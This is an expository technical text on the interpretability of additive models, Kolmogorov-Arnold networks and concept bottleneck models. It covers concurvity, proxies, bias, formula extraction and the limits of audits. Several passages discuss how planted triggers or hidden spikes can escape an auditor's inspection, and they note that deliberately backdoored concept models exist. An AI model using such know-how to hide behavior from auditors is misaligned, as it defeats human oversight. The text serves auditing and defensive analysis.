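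This is an extreme case of concurvity, where a sum of other features' curves can reproduce one feature's curve. Concurvity can occur even when the features are uncorrelated. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which X₁ is a random number, as likely to be negative as positive, and X₂ is its absolute value. Their correlation is zero, but a V-shaped curve for X₁ adds exactly as much to the score as a straight line for X₂. Neural networks make the problem worse because they can learn almost any shape.

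Siems and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

(prediction error) + λ × (average of |Corr(fᵢ(Xᵢ), fⱼ(Xⱼ))| over all pairs of features)

The most detailed test of the penalty used Californian house prices, with 60 models trained with the penalty and 60 without, each from different random starting weights. Without the penalty, the curves for the number of households and for population largely canceled each other out, so each feature looked more important than it was. With the penalty, both contributed little. The average correlation between curves could fall from about 0.2 to 0.05, while validation error rose from 0.59 to 0.66 and test error from about 0.58 to 0.64.

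In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, the additive form raised the error on this dataset by 0.07. The penalty raises it by nearly as much again, although Siems and colleagues describe the result as maintaining high accuracy.

The penalized models were more consistent with one another, but their curves weren't necessarily right. When features were closely related, such as latitude and longitude, a model tended to rely on one of them, and which one depended on its starting weights. Even a penalty of zero doesn't make the curves unique. Suppose each value of x is as likely as its negative, the data includes x as two identical features, and the value to predict is x + x². Because x and x² are uncorrelated, a model can assign x to the first copy and x² to the second, or the reverse, or the whole sum to one copy. All three versions have zero penalty and make the same predictions.

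Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in trained models. As they increased the penalty, the curves for two correlated features became less correlated but still depended on each other in a nonlinear way. They also trained models on artificial data in which the answer depends directly on three of seven features, one of which is roughly the square of a fourth. A model with the correct three features had an error of 0.528. A model that used the fourth feature in place of its square had an error of 0.539, with a spread of about 0.01 between runs. Because accuracy hardly distinguishes the two explanations, they recommend showing experts several good models instead of one.

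### Equally accurate models with different curves

The choice of training method also affects the curves. Chang and colleagues compared additive models on ten datasets and found that the average AUC of the four best methods differed by only about 0.2 percentage points, but the methods' plots could lead to opposite conclusions. On the Broward County data about rearrests, race had a strong effect in a spline model but almost none in a tree-based model. Predicted risk also rose steeply with a defendant's length of stay in the spline model, while length of stay had no effect in a third model. The AUCs of these three models were between 74.2% and 74.5%, with a spread of about 1.5 points between runs.

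Chang and colleagues then replaced the real labels with labels generated by known additive models to compare each learned curve with the true one. Each method did better when a model of its own kind had generated the labels. Tree-based models put a jump in the blood pressure curve at 225 even when the true curve was smooth. In the real data, Chang and colleagues found drops in risk near 175, 200 and 225, which probably reflect the levels at which doctors start stronger treatment. A jump in a plot may therefore come from treatment decisions or from the training method.

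More recent evidence is somewhat more reassuring. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) compared curves from four ways of building an additive model and found that they agreed closely, although some were stepped and others smooth. But Di Cecco acknowledges that different methods could in principle reach similar accuracy with different curves when the features are correlated.

Despite these disagreements, each plot still accurately describes its own model. A defendant's lawyer can use the race curve to check whether a tool adds points for race, but a researcher studying whether race affects the risk of rearrest needs more than the curve from one accurate model.

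### Proxies for a feature nobody sees

A flat race curve shows only that the model adds no points for race directly. Race may still affect the score through other features. In a constructed example, 90% of the people in neighborhood A and 10% of those in neighborhood B belong to a certain group, and group members have scores 1 point higher in the training data. If developers leave group membership out of the model's inputs, the best-fitting neighborhood curve gives people in A 0.8 points more than people in B. The plot is labeled "neighborhood" and doesn't show that the difference comes from group membership.

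Agarwal and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep such a feature during training and set its curve to zero afterwards. In the example, the group curve can then account for the whole point and leave the neighborhood curve flat. This works less well the more closely neighborhood and group are related, because concurvity lets part of the effect stay in the neighborhood curve.

Something similar can happen even when the feature is in the table. Chang and colleagues compared two tree-based methods, one that improves each feature's curve in turn and one that always improves the most useful curve next. On the rearrest data, the two had almost the same AUC, but the second gave race and sex little or no effect. Chang and colleagues warn that correlated features may have absorbed the bias, in which case users wouldn't notice it.

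They also found that models using fewer features can be worse for small groups. On the rearrest data, the second method's loss was 0.5% higher overall and 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. But there were only 31 Asian defendants, and the loss for the 11 Native Americans fell by 2.3%. Census data on income are firmer evidence. On those data, the loss rose by 5.3% overall and by 19% for the 271 people in the smallest racial category.

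A single curve can also hide differences between groups because it is the same for everyone. When Agarwal and colleagues fitted separate race curves for men and women to the rearrest data, the curve for men resembled the original, since men made up 81% of the dataset. Predicted risk was lower for Black women than for Black men, but higher for white and Hispanic women than for white and Hispanic men. The original plot could not have shown these differences. They may not be real, though, because the AUC for women improved only from 0.716 to 0.723, well within the spread between runs.

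### Spikes between the plotted points

A curve describes its network exactly, but a plot contains only a limited number of points. In this constructed example, x is income in thousands of dollars, and the income curve is

f(x) = 200 × [max(0, x − 50) − 2·max(0, x − 50.01) + max(0, x − 50.02)]

A neural additive model's curve for one feature could be zero except between 50 and 50.02, where it rises to 2 and falls back. A plot with a point at every 0.5 would show a flat line. Such a spike could come from an odd cluster in the training data, or someone could have planted it.

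Software can find the spike without plotting the curve. Many neural networks are built from ReLUs, units that apply the function max(0, t). In a network with one layer of them, unit j computes max(0, wⱼx + bⱼ), which bends only at x = −bⱼ/wⱼ. The curve is straight between bends, so its highest and lowest values must be at a bend or at an end of the range. Here the bends are at 50, 50.01 and 50.02, where the values are 0, 2 and 0.

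The same method works for deeper networks. The software finds the bends from the first layer, then checks each straight piece between them for bends from the second layer, and repeats this for each later layer. The three-layer networks that Agarwal and colleagues used have 64, 64 and 32 units, so each curve has at most 65 × 65 × 33 = 139,425 straight pieces, which a computer can list quickly.

Agarwal and colleagues also designed a unit for learning jagged curves, because ordinary networks tended to smooth over real jumps. With the cap they used in their experiments, it computes

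min(1, max(0, e^w · (x − b)))

which bends at b and at b + e^(−w). They start training with w around 3 to 4, so a typical unit rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of only 0.02 to 0.05 on the scale of the network's input. This makes narrow spikes easier to learn, but a network of 1,024 such units still has at most 2,048 bends. Networks built from smooth functions have no bends to list, so an evaluator would need a limit on how steep the curve can be to know how closely to space the points.

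A complete list of a curve's bends doesn't show whether a spike matters in practice. Agarwal and colleagues shade each plot by the number of training examples in each part of the range. If a spike lies where there are no examples, test accuracy probably won't reveal it, so a reader has to decide whether it makes sense.

### Effects that add up across plots

Someone who studies every curve separately can still be surprised by their sum. Suppose two yes-or-no features each add 2 points when present, β is −3, and the model flags a case when its score is above zero. The usual link function converts the scores to probabilities:

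| First feature | Second feature | Score | Probability | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | −3 | 4.7% | no |
| yes | no | −1 | 26.9% | no |
| no | yes | −1 | 26.9% | no |
| yes | yes | 1 | 73.1% | yes |

An evaluator who starts from a case with neither feature and adds only one of them will not see the decision change, because it changes only when both are present. Each plot shows a step of 2 points, though, so anyone who adds both steps to −3 can predict the result. Such predictions are harder when many features have small effects. If ten features each add 0.4 points, the model flags a case only when at least eight are present, and no single plot looks remarkable.

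An additive model can't represent the exclusive-or rule, which flags a case when exactly one of the two features is present. For any additive score,

score(no, no) + score(yes, yes) = score(yes, no) + score(no, yes)

because both sides contain β twice and each of the four curve values once. Exclusive-or would require the two scores on the right to be above zero and the two on the left to be zero or below, so the sides couldn't be equal. For the same reason, a change in one feature can't raise the score for some people and lower it for others. Unlike a concept bottleneck, an additive model of raw features has no encoder that could adjust the inputs to get around this, so it gets some of the answers wrong.

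Di Cecco turns the equation into a test for any model. Take two cases, a and b, swap their values for one feature, and compute

Q = score(a) − score(a with b's value) − score(b with a's value) + score(b)

Di Cecco proves that Q is zero for every feature and every pair of cases exactly when the model is additive, provided the features can take any combination of values. In the table above, Q is −3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 0. Using the probabilities instead gives 0.24, because the conversion to probabilities isn't additive. An evaluator therefore has to apply the test to the scores.

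Ruling out such interactions reduces accuracy on some datasets. On Californian house prices, Di Cecco's unrestricted network had a mean squared error of 0.282, compared with 0.338 for the best exactly additive model. On three of the six main datasets, an additive model did better than the unrestricted network, most clearly in predicting the strength of concrete, where its error was 32.3 compared with 64.2. Di Cecco attributes this to the restriction preventing overfitting on small, noisy datasets.

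The same explanation probably applies to the results on three medical datasets with 303 to 768 patients each. Every additive method beat the unrestricted network on them, except that the tree-based model had a larger error in predicting the progression of diabetes (0.332 against 0.320). Di Cecco omits this exception. On small medical datasets, developers may therefore have little to gain from a less readable model.

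### Pairs of features and flexible curves

Each term in a neural additive model depends on one named input, so a person can check it completely. The failures so far have therefore come mostly from readers overlooking something and from correlated data. Developers often relax the one-input restriction to improve accuracy.

The smallest change is to add terms for pairs of features, f₁₂(x₁, x₂), which a person can view as heat maps. A single pair term can represent exclusive-or, and its heat map shows the pattern. But *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) notes that D features have D(D − 1)/2 possible pairs. The 46 features in the pneumonia data form 1,035 pairs, and Caruana and colleagues used ten of them.

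Pair terms also add more ways to assign the same effect. Suppose two yes-or-no features always agree in the training data. A 2-point effect could then belong to the first feature, to the second, or to a pair term for "both present", and all three versions would fit equally well. For a new case with only the first feature, the first version adds 2 points and the other two add nothing. In *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, Kuskova (2026) studies this problem in time-series models and proves that interactions are identifiable only under certain conditions on which combinations of values occur.

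Other designs do not give each feature one fixed curve. *Neural Additive Experts* (2026) describes a model with several curves for each feature, which it mixes in proportions that depend on the whole input. One curve for age might add a point and another might subtract one, with their proportions depending on the neighborhood. Being 52 would then raise the score in one neighborhood and lower it in another, which no single curve for age could show. A penalty during training limits how much the curves for a feature differ.

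Di Cecco instead trains an ordinary network with a penalty on Q². On the house price data, a light penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the error only from 0.370 to 0.378. Di Cecco argues that such a nearly additive model can be easier to read than an exactly additive one, whose curves may become very jagged to make up for missing interactions. However, the nearly additive model's plots no longer describe it exactly. Di Cecco also acknowledges that interactions may remain in regions the training data don't cover, because the penalty uses cases from those data. Hidden behavior could therefore remain for unusual combinations of values, even if the measured interaction is very small.

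### Learned inputs

Additive models are hardest to interpret when their inputs have no clear meaning. Agarwal and colleagues trained one on 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. For confidentiality, the data contained only the time, the amount and unnamed mixtures of the original features. The model was very accurate, with an AUC of 0.980, and its curves were as exact as any others. But a reader can't learn the reason for a prediction from a curve that rises with an unknown mixture of features.

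If the inputs are scores from an image encoder, they can leak as in a concept bottleneck, however readable the additive head is.

Other models keep the curves for named features and add the output of a deep network that receives an image. This output works like a residual path, so the same effect can be attributed to the curves or to the network. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the two parts are not identifiable under concurvity, which here means the network can reproduce the effect of a named feature, such as age, from the image. If developers set the age curve to zero because age should not count, the prediction may still depend on age through the network.

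## Kolmogorov-Arnold networks: why readable edges do not make a readable network

An additive model applies a curve to each input and adds the results. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network passes such sums through further curves, so it can represent effects that no sum of one-input curves can. But this also makes each curve's effect on the output depend on the other curves.

### The theorem

In 1957, Kolmogorov and Arnold showed that two layers of curves are enough for any continuous function f of n numbers, each between 0 and 1:

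f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_qp(x_p) ), with q from 1 to 2n + 1 and p from 1 to n

where every φ and every Φ is a continuous function of one variable. With two inputs there are five inner sums. Each contains one curve for x₁ and one for x₂, each sum then passes through an outer curve, and the five results add up to f. Addition is thus the only operation that ever combines two numbers.

This is easy to see for some functions. Division of positive numbers, for example, can be written as x/y = exp(log x − log y), which takes two inner curves and one outer curve. For 12/4, the logarithms are 2.485 and 1.386, their difference is 1.099, and the exponential of that is 3.

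One way to represent a function without such convenient structure is to pack both inputs into a single number. The inner curve for x puts a zero after every decimal digit, so 0.27 becomes 0.2070, and the inner curve for y puts a zero before every digit, so 0.58 becomes 0.0508. Their sum is 0.2578, which contains the digits of x and y in alternating positions. The outer curve can then separate them and return whatever f(0.27, 0.58) should be. The inner curves are the same for every f, so someone who plotted them would learn nothing about the function.

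These inner curves are discontinuous. The first one jumps from about 0.109 to 0.2 as x passes 0.2. Continuous curves cannot give every pair of numbers a different value with only one sum, which is why the theorem needs several sums. The continuous curves it uses are very irregular.

### The dispute of 1989 to 1991

Because of this irregularity, Girosi and Poggio (1989) declared the theorem irrelevant to neural networks in *Representation Properties of Networks*. In *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning*, they called it "almost irrelevant" for networks that learn. A network learns from a limited number of examples and has to estimate the values between them, which works only if its functions are reasonably smooth. According to *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025), the theorem no longer holds if the curves must be continuously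 differentiable, meaning that their slope never jumps.

Kůrková (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, replied that a network doesn't need the exact functions. She agreed that they are highly nonsmooth and can have fractal graphs, with detail at every scale. But she proved a version of the theorem in which sums of terms like a·σ(bx + c), where σ is a fixed S-shaped function, approximate each curve arbitrarily closely. She also gave an upper bound on the number of terms needed.

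Terms of this kind are the units of an ordinary neural network, so Kůrková's reply makes the theorem relevant by turning its curves into ordinary networks. The reply supports the claim that networks can represent a great many functions, but it gives no reason to expect that a person could read the resulting network.

### Splines on the edges

Most later attempts to build networks on the theorem kept its two layers and its width of 2n + 1. According to Quanta Magazine's *Novel Architecture Makes Neural Networks More Understandable*, the physicist Ziming Liu also began with two-layer prototypes, but none did well on the scientific tasks he intended them for. The design eventually published in *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) allows any number of layers of any width.

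In this design, the edge function is

φ(x) = w_b · x/(1 + e^(−x)) + w_s · spline(x)

The first term is a fixed smooth curve that many ordinary networks also use. The spline is a weighted sum of small overlapping bumps, and training adjusts the weights. *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Khalid, Freire and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cubic spline on 50 intervals, which has 53 bumps. Only four of them are nonzero at any given x, so training can reshape one part of the curve without changing the rest.

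Extra layers can make the curves smoother. Liu and colleagues tested this on a function of four inputs that nests squares inside sines and sines inside an exponential. A three-layer network learned 11 smooth curves. A two-layer network with the theorem's width of nine had 45 curves, some of which oscillated wildly, and was less accurate. The theorem guarantees that two layers are enough in principle, but the deeper network was easier to read in this case.

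To make a network readable, developers first train one that is larger than necessary, using a penalty that favors few active connections, and prune the parts that contribute little. Then they compare each remaining curve with a library of formulas and replace it with the one that fits best, so that a person can write down the whole network as a formula. If the data come from exp(sin(πx) + y²), the ideal result has three edges, labeled as a sine, a square and an exponential.

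### Products from sums

A network with a single layer of curves is an additive model, and it can't multiply, for the same reason that it can't represent exclusive-or. A second layer removes this limit, because it can build a product out of squares. Expanding two squares gives

(x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y²

(x − y)² = x² − 2xy + y²

and subtracting the second line from the first leaves 4xy, so

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

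For 3 and 5, the product is ((3 + 5)² − (3 − 5)²)/4 = (64 − 4)/4 = 15. Further layers can multiply these products again, so a deep enough network can build any polynomial, including terms that depend on all the inputs. Schmidt-Hieber (2021) also regards composition as essential to the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem.

When Liu and colleagues trained a small network to multiply, it found a different solution, based on 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²). Both solutions fit a network with two inputs, two inner nodes and six curves. Here u is the value at node A and v the value at node B:

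| Edge | Textbook solution | Learned solution |
|---|---|---|
| x to node A | x | x |
| y to node A | y | y |
| x to node B | x | x² |
| y to node B | −y | y² |
| node A to answer | u²/4 | u²/2 |
| node B to answer | −v²/4 | −v/2 |

The two networks produce the same output for every input, but four of their six plots differ. Someone who looked only at the edge from x to node B would see a straight line in one network and a parabola in the other. In additive models, this kind of ambiguity arises only when features can substitute for one another, but here it arises even when x and y are unrelated.

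*SW-KAN* (2026) describes a later version of the architecture, KAN 2.0, which adds nodes that multiply their inputs directly, so a reader can recognize those products without doing any algebra. But additive nodes can still build products out of squares, so the display may not show every multiplication.

### An ordinary network as a set of curves

Any ordinary network can also be drawn as a Kolmogorov-Arnold network. In an ordinary network, a node j adds up weighted signals from the nodes before it:

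z_j = b_j + Σ_i w_ji · σ(z_i)

Here w_ji is a weight, b_j a constant and σ the fixed activation function. If node j has m incoming connections, define an edge function for each one:

φ_ji(z) = w_ji · σ(z) + b_j/m

These edge functions sum to exactly z_j. For connections from the inputs, each edge function is the straight line w·x + b/m. The new network has one curve for every weight in the old one and gives the same outputs.

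For example, max(0, x + y) − 2·max(0, x + y − 1) is a small ordinary network that computes exclusive-or for inputs of 0 or 1. The result is 0 if both inputs are 0, 1 if exactly one is 1, and 2 − 2 = 0 if both are 1. The same network written as a Kolmogorov-Arnold network has four straight lines as edge functions in the first layer and two bent lines in the second.

The edge function of Liu and colleagues already includes an activation function multiplied by w_b, and Khalid and colleagues note that in theory this could be any standard activation function. The spline only has to supply the constants and, in the first layer, the straight lines. Liu and colleagues acknowledge as reasonable the criticism that one can rewrite either kind of network as the other.

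After the conversion, every curve beyond the first layer is the same activation function, stretched, flipped or shifted. A reader learns no more from plotting thousands of these curves than from the original table of weights. An auditor could convert any ordinary network this way, even one with a planted trigger. A procedure that could reveal all hidden behavior in any Kolmogorov-Arnold network would therefore work for any ordinary network too, so auditing this architecture is, in the worst case, at least as hard as auditing a black box.

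The architecture alone doesn't make a Kolmogorov-Arnold network readable. A small, pruned network trained on a physics problem may be easier to read than an image classifier, so an auditor has to judge each network by its size and the curves it has learned.

### Sums without names

In an additive model, a spike in a curve occurs at a meaningful input value, such as a certain income. In the later layers of a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, it occurs at a value of a sum computed inside the network. Suppose five yes-or-no inputs feed into a node through linear functions with slopes of 17, 29, 41, 58 and 73, and the curve from that node to the output is zero except for a narrow spike at 131.

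All six plots are easy to read, but they don't directly show when the spike affects the answer. To find out, someone has to work out which of the 32 combinations of inputs add up to 131. The only two that do are the fourth and fifth inputs (58 + 73) and the first, third and fifth inputs (17 + 41 + 73), so adding one more input to either combination makes the effect disappear.

A computer can check 32 combinations instantly, but 100 inputs have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations. This is the subset-sum problem, and no known method solves it quickly for every list of large numbers. Trained networks may rarely contain such a hard case, but the example has only one node between the inputs and the answer, and real networks can have hundreds.

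A spline's plot may also leave out values that the spline can receive. Liu and colleagues adjust the range of each spline during training to the values that reach it, but an unusual combination of ordinary inputs can later produce a sum outside that range, where training never shaped the curve. A reader can check whether a plot covers the possible values of a named input such as age, but for an unnamed sum they would have to calculate the range from all the earlier curves.

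### Counting the curves

The number of edge functions in a Kolmogorov-Arnold network is the sum of the products of neighboring layer widths. For 100 inputs, the network in the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem has 201 inner nodes and one output, so it has 100 × 201 + 201 = 20,301 edge functions. An additive model of the same inputs has 100. At one minute per plot, a reader would need about 338 hours to read all 20,301, and would then still have to work out how they combine.

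Networks in scientific work are often far smaller. *Holomorphic Neural ODEs with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Interpretable Discovery of Complex Dynamics* (2026) uses a network with 20 curves, and *Many-body mobility edges in one dimension* (2026) uses one with 25.

| Network | Layer widths | Edge functions |
|---|---|---|
| Complex dynamics | 2, 5, 2 | 20 |
| Mobility edges | 4, 5, 1 | 25 |
| Properties of knots | 17, 1, 14 | 31 |
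| Theorem's shape for 100 inputs | 100, 201, 1 | 20,301 |
| Reproducing a picture | 2, 128, 128, 128, 128, 1 | 49,536 |

The last network comes from Liu and colleagues' experiments. Its only inputs are the two coordinates of a point in a picture, but it has 49,536 curves, more than twice as many as the theorem's shape for 100 inputs. It reproduced three test pictures more accurately than a standard network with about as many parameters, and took roughly 10 to 16 times as long to train. Although each curve is as easy to plot as the curve for age in an additive model, nobody could read the whole network in any useful sense.

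None of these papers measures leakage the way researchers do in concept models, and an inner sum has no true value to compare it with, just as a prototype's similarity score has none. The evidence that these networks can hide behavior comes instead from what composed curves can express and how unreliably they convert to formulas.

### Results on small scientific problems

The best evidence for readability comes from problems with few variables. Liu and colleagues repeated a DeepMind study that had used a neural network to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from 17 others. Their Kolmogorov-Arnold network was right 81.6% of the time with about 200 parameters, while DeepMind's network was right 78% of the time with about 300,000.

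Its plot also showed which inputs mattered. Liu and colleagues made curves more opaque the more they contributed, and three inputs stood out. The earlier team had found the same three with a separate attribution method. A network given only those three reached 78.2%.

This is an advantage over the larger network, but the successful network is unusually simple. Its 17 input curves add up to a single number, and 14 further curves convert that number into scores for the possible signatures. The part that computes the single number is an additive model. The result shows that a person can learn something from a network of this size and shape, but it is much weaker evidence that a person can learn from deep networks with many inner nodes.

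Liu and colleagues also trained 200 networks to look for relations among all 18 properties, without telling them which one to predict. The networks fell into three groups, each pointing to a relation mathematicians already knew. Liu and colleagues describe the findings as probably reliable but concede that none were new. They also report that the architecture came second to last on GEOBENCH, a benchmark for recovering formulas from data. They attribute this to its ability to fit functions that have no simple formula, and argue that such benchmarks don't measure its advantages, such as letting a user watch and guide the training.

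Somvanshi and colleagues list, among applied successes, a model that predicts the pressure and flow of small electrically driven pumps. It was more accurate than an ordinary network and yielded formulas. They add that accuracy declines when the data are noisy.

Broader comparisons are less favorable. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, a critical assessment by Hou, Ji and colleagues (2024, last revised September 2025), compares the architecture with ordinary networks, controlling for parameter count and computation, and reports "substantial discrepancies between theoretical claims and empirical evidence". Khalid and colleagues likewise cite studies in which Kolmogorov-Arnold networks don't consistently do better with equal computation. If the gain in accuracy is uncertain, readability becomes a more important reason to choose them.

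### Turning curves into formulas

*SW-KAN*, a paper from October 2026, still presents the architecture's edge functions as something users can inspect directly and convert into formulas. A formula would solve much of the reading problem, since a person can analyze it without looking at plots. But it helps only if it describes what the network does and retraining on the same data produces the same formula.

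The usual method fits a formula to each curve separately, and several formulas often fit about equally well. Suppose the values that reach an edge during training lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and its curve follows sin(x). The function 1.414 × tanh(0.707x) differs from it by at most about 0.0007 in that range. At x = 3, however, the sine is 0.14 and the tanh function is 1.37, because the sine oscillates while the tanh function levels off. The choice between them therefore matters for any input outside the training range. It can also matter inside the range if a later curve is steep and magnifies the small difference.

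Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, tested how much this affects results. They used ten physics formulas from a standard benchmark, with up to 2,000 training examples each, and a library of 25 candidate functions. They varied the network width, the penalty strength, the number of pruning rounds and the random seed, which set both the starting values and the data split.

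They compared the usual method with a greedy one that tests each candidate inside the network. It works as follows:

1. Choose the most important curve that is not yet a formula.
2. Replace it with a candidate from the library and retrain the whole network briefly.
3. Record the error, restore the network, and repeat this with the other candidates.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest error and move on to the next curve.

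The table shows the average error of the resulting formulas over three seeds, with the standard deviation. The names are the benchmark's codes for the physics formulas. Errors in different rows are not comparable because the quantities differ.

| Target | Usual method | Greedy method |
|---|---|---|
| I.13.4 | 1,310 ± 2,210 | 0.74 ± 0.39 |
| I.12.1 | 107 ± 143 | 0.072 ± 0.023 |
| I.10.7 | 0.061 ± 0.014 | 0.0026 ± 0.0025 |
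| II.34.29a | 0.00072 ± 0.00012 | 0.00064 ± 0.00035 |

In the first two rows, the standard deviation is larger than the average, which means that at least one run was far worse than the others. For I.13.4, a single run must account for nearly all of the error. Each of these networks had two multiplying nodes, but the ability to multiply directly did not make extraction reliable.

When Sovrano and colleagues varied the other settings, testing inside the network gave the lowest median error on seven of the ten targets. The largest improvement was on I.12.1, where the median error fell by 99.8%, from 9.49 to 0.021. On the other three targets, the best method fitted each curve separately but built the curves from bell-shaped functions instead of splines. On one of these, the improvement over the usual method was only 13.6% and not statistically significant.

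The comparison may somewhat favor the greedy method over the usual one. Developers can add a preference for simple formulas, but Sovrano and colleagues switched this off to isolate the effect of testing candidates inside the network. The greedy method also used more computation.

The study also gives less direct evidence about explanations than about errors. Sovrano and colleagues write that the usual method often produced different formulas after minor changes in the settings, but they compared the formulas by eye and didn't measure how often two runs agreed. They point out that agreement is hard to define, because two expressions that look different may be mathematically equivalent, or may be different functions that can't be told apart on the available range. A low error therefore doesn't establish that the formula is correct.

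Testing candidates inside the network also takes more training steps as networks grow. With 25 candidates and 100 training steps for each, every curve takes 2,500 steps. The knot network has 31 curves and would need 77,500 steps. A network with the theorem's shape and 100 inputs has 20,301 curves and would need about 51 million steps, unless pruning removed most of the curves first.

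## What an audit of these models can rule out

An auditor reads the displayed parts of a model to predict what it will do on untested inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) partly defines understanding how a network decides as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, "even on arbitrary inputs". The definition also includes other practical successes, such as controlling the network more precisely. But to rule out hidden behavior, an auditor must be able to predict what the model will do, because ordinary tests seldom include the inputs where hidden behavior appears.

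### Gender bias in a concept model

A model can usually identify the activity in a photograph without using the person's gender. A concept layer should help exclude gender, because a list of objects and places leaves out faces. Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, using 20,792 photographs of people in 200 activities, such as frying and pedaling. Men and women were about equally common overall, but within an activity the more common gender made up 61.5% of the photographs on average. The language model GPT-3 generated the concepts, and CLIP scored each photograph on each one.

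Tong and colleagues measured how well one can guess a person's gender from the model's predicted activity alone. Some success is unavoidable because the activities are unbalanced by gender. The researchers therefore added random errors to the true activity labels until the labels were only as accurate as the model, measured how well one can guess gender from those labels, and subtracted this from the first result. The difference, called bias amplification, would be zero for a model whose mistakes were unrelated to gender.

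The table includes two remedies. The top-k filter keeps only the highest concept scores for each photograph and sets the rest to zero. Adversarial debiasing trains a second network to predict gender from the model's output, and trains the model to make those predictions fail.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification | Accuracy, debiased | Bias amplification, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 30.74% | 7.12% | – | – |
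| Ordinary network | 44.10% | 8.68% | 42.83% | 7.21% |
| Concept model | 41.51% | 8.19% | 40.06% | 6.87% |
| Concept model with top-k filter | 43.35% | 7.84% | 42.69% | 6.29% |

The concept layer lowered the bias by half a percentage point, and the filter lowered it by another 0.35 points. These are averages of five runs with no reported spread, so differences this small could be due to chance. Tong and colleagues say that their best model reduces bias by 28%, but that is relative to the ordinary network before debiasing. The reduction is 23% relative to the unfiltered concept model and 13% relative to the debiased ordinary network.

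An auditor who deletes the concepts that look related to gender may not reduce a model's bias. Tong and colleagues asked a language model to rate how closely each concept related to gender, removed the 46 with the highest ratings, and retrained the model, but the bias did not fall. Setting those concepts' scores to zero in the original model, without retraining, reduced bias amplification by 0.3 points and accuracy by about 0.6 points. They suspect that the retrained model used gender information in the remaining concepts. When they trained a model to predict gender from the concept scores, the most useful concepts for recognizing men included "clay" and "a mat" as well as "a necktie".

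They attribute the remaining bias to leakage, which is plausible but hard to confirm. If women appear more often in the kitchen photographs, even the true value of "a stove" contains information about gender. Without true values for the concepts, nobody can tell how much of the bias comes from leakage and how much from correlations like this. Either way, the concept names don't show an auditor how much the model's answers depend on gender.

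The largest contributions to a model's answer may not be enough to explain it. For one photograph of a person frying food, the model answered correctly, and the largest contributions came from sensible concepts such as "a stove", "a kitchen" and "an oven". But 332 concepts contributed, and the smallest 307 contributions added up to about as much as the largest eight. When Tong and colleagues kept only the 25 largest, the answer changed to "cooking", so someone who read only those 25 would have seen a reasonable explanation for an answer the model didn't give.

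All of this bias was unintended, but researchers have also deliberately planted behavior in concept bottleneck models, which performed normally unless a trigger was present. Parisini and colleagues mention this risk in their introduction.

### What hard concepts guarantee

One kind of concept bottleneck model does allow a firm conclusion. Suppose the model rounds every concept to yes or no before the head sees it, has no side channel, and has a head that a person can read. Let c(x) be the true concepts for an input x, ĉ(x) the displayed ones, and f the head. The answer is then

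y = f(ĉ(x))

If the answer is wrong, either ĉ(x) differs from c(x) and at least one displayed concept is false, or ĉ(x) equals c(x) and the head gives a wrong answer for that combination of concepts. In the second case, the head gives the same answer for every other input with that combination, so a reader of the head can find the rule before anyone uses the model.

This holds regardless of how the encoder was produced, so it covers both planted and accidental behavior. Parisini and colleagues tested the related claim that hard models don't leak. Neither of their two leakage scores differed significantly from zero in hard models trained on several datasets.

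Some models described as hard don't meet the conditions. The model by Havasi and colleagues, for example, uses the encoder's probabilities to weight the head's answers. In the earlier example, the head gives a species 0.6 with black wings and 0.1 without them. The weighted average is 0.375 if the encoder gives "black wings" a probability of 0.55, and 0.575 if it gives 0.95. A display of only rounded concepts would show "black wings: yes" both times, but the model would reject the species in the first case and accept it in the second. To restore the guarantee, developers would have to round the probabilities before they reach the head, which would reduce accuracy.

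The guarantee also doesn't prevent the encoder from getting a concept wrong. Suppose a hard version of the biopsy model outputs "high grade: no" for every slide from one rarely used scanner. When the tumor is in fact high grade, the head does exactly what its weights suggest, but the recommendation is wrong. The error is visible in the concept output, but a pathologist has to check the slide to catch it.

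Checking a sample in advance won't find an error in the model's concepts if the error is rare enough. If it affects one input in a million, an auditor has to check about 3 million random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 20 concepts per input and ten seconds per concept, that takes about 167,000 hours. The alternative is to compare the concepts with the input every time the model makes a decision that matters.

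A person can check a concept only if the input shows whether it is true. The bird dataset assigns concepts to species rather than to individual photographs, so a bird photographed from behind may be labeled "striped breast". A person looking at that photograph can't confirm or correct the label.

### Reading the head

The guarantee also depends on someone being able to find the wrong rules in the head. With k yes-or-no concepts, the head can receive 2ᵏ inputs. For 20 concepts that is 1,048,576, and a computer can list the head's output for each one in moments, even if the head is a neural network. An auditor can then search the list for unacceptable cases, such as a recommendation for surgery when there is no bone spur.

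The 112 concepts in the bird dataset have about 5 × 10³³ possible combinations. Listing them at a billion per second would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ years. The roughly 5,800 test photographs cover at most 5,800 or so of these combinations. If the head can be any function, its outputs on those combinations don't limit its outputs on the rest.

A linear head is much easier to check because each concept always adds the same amount. In this constructed example, a model recommends surgery if the score is above zero:

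score = −2.5 + 3 × (bone spur) + 1 × (narrow joint) + 1 × (stiffness) − 2 × (recent injury)

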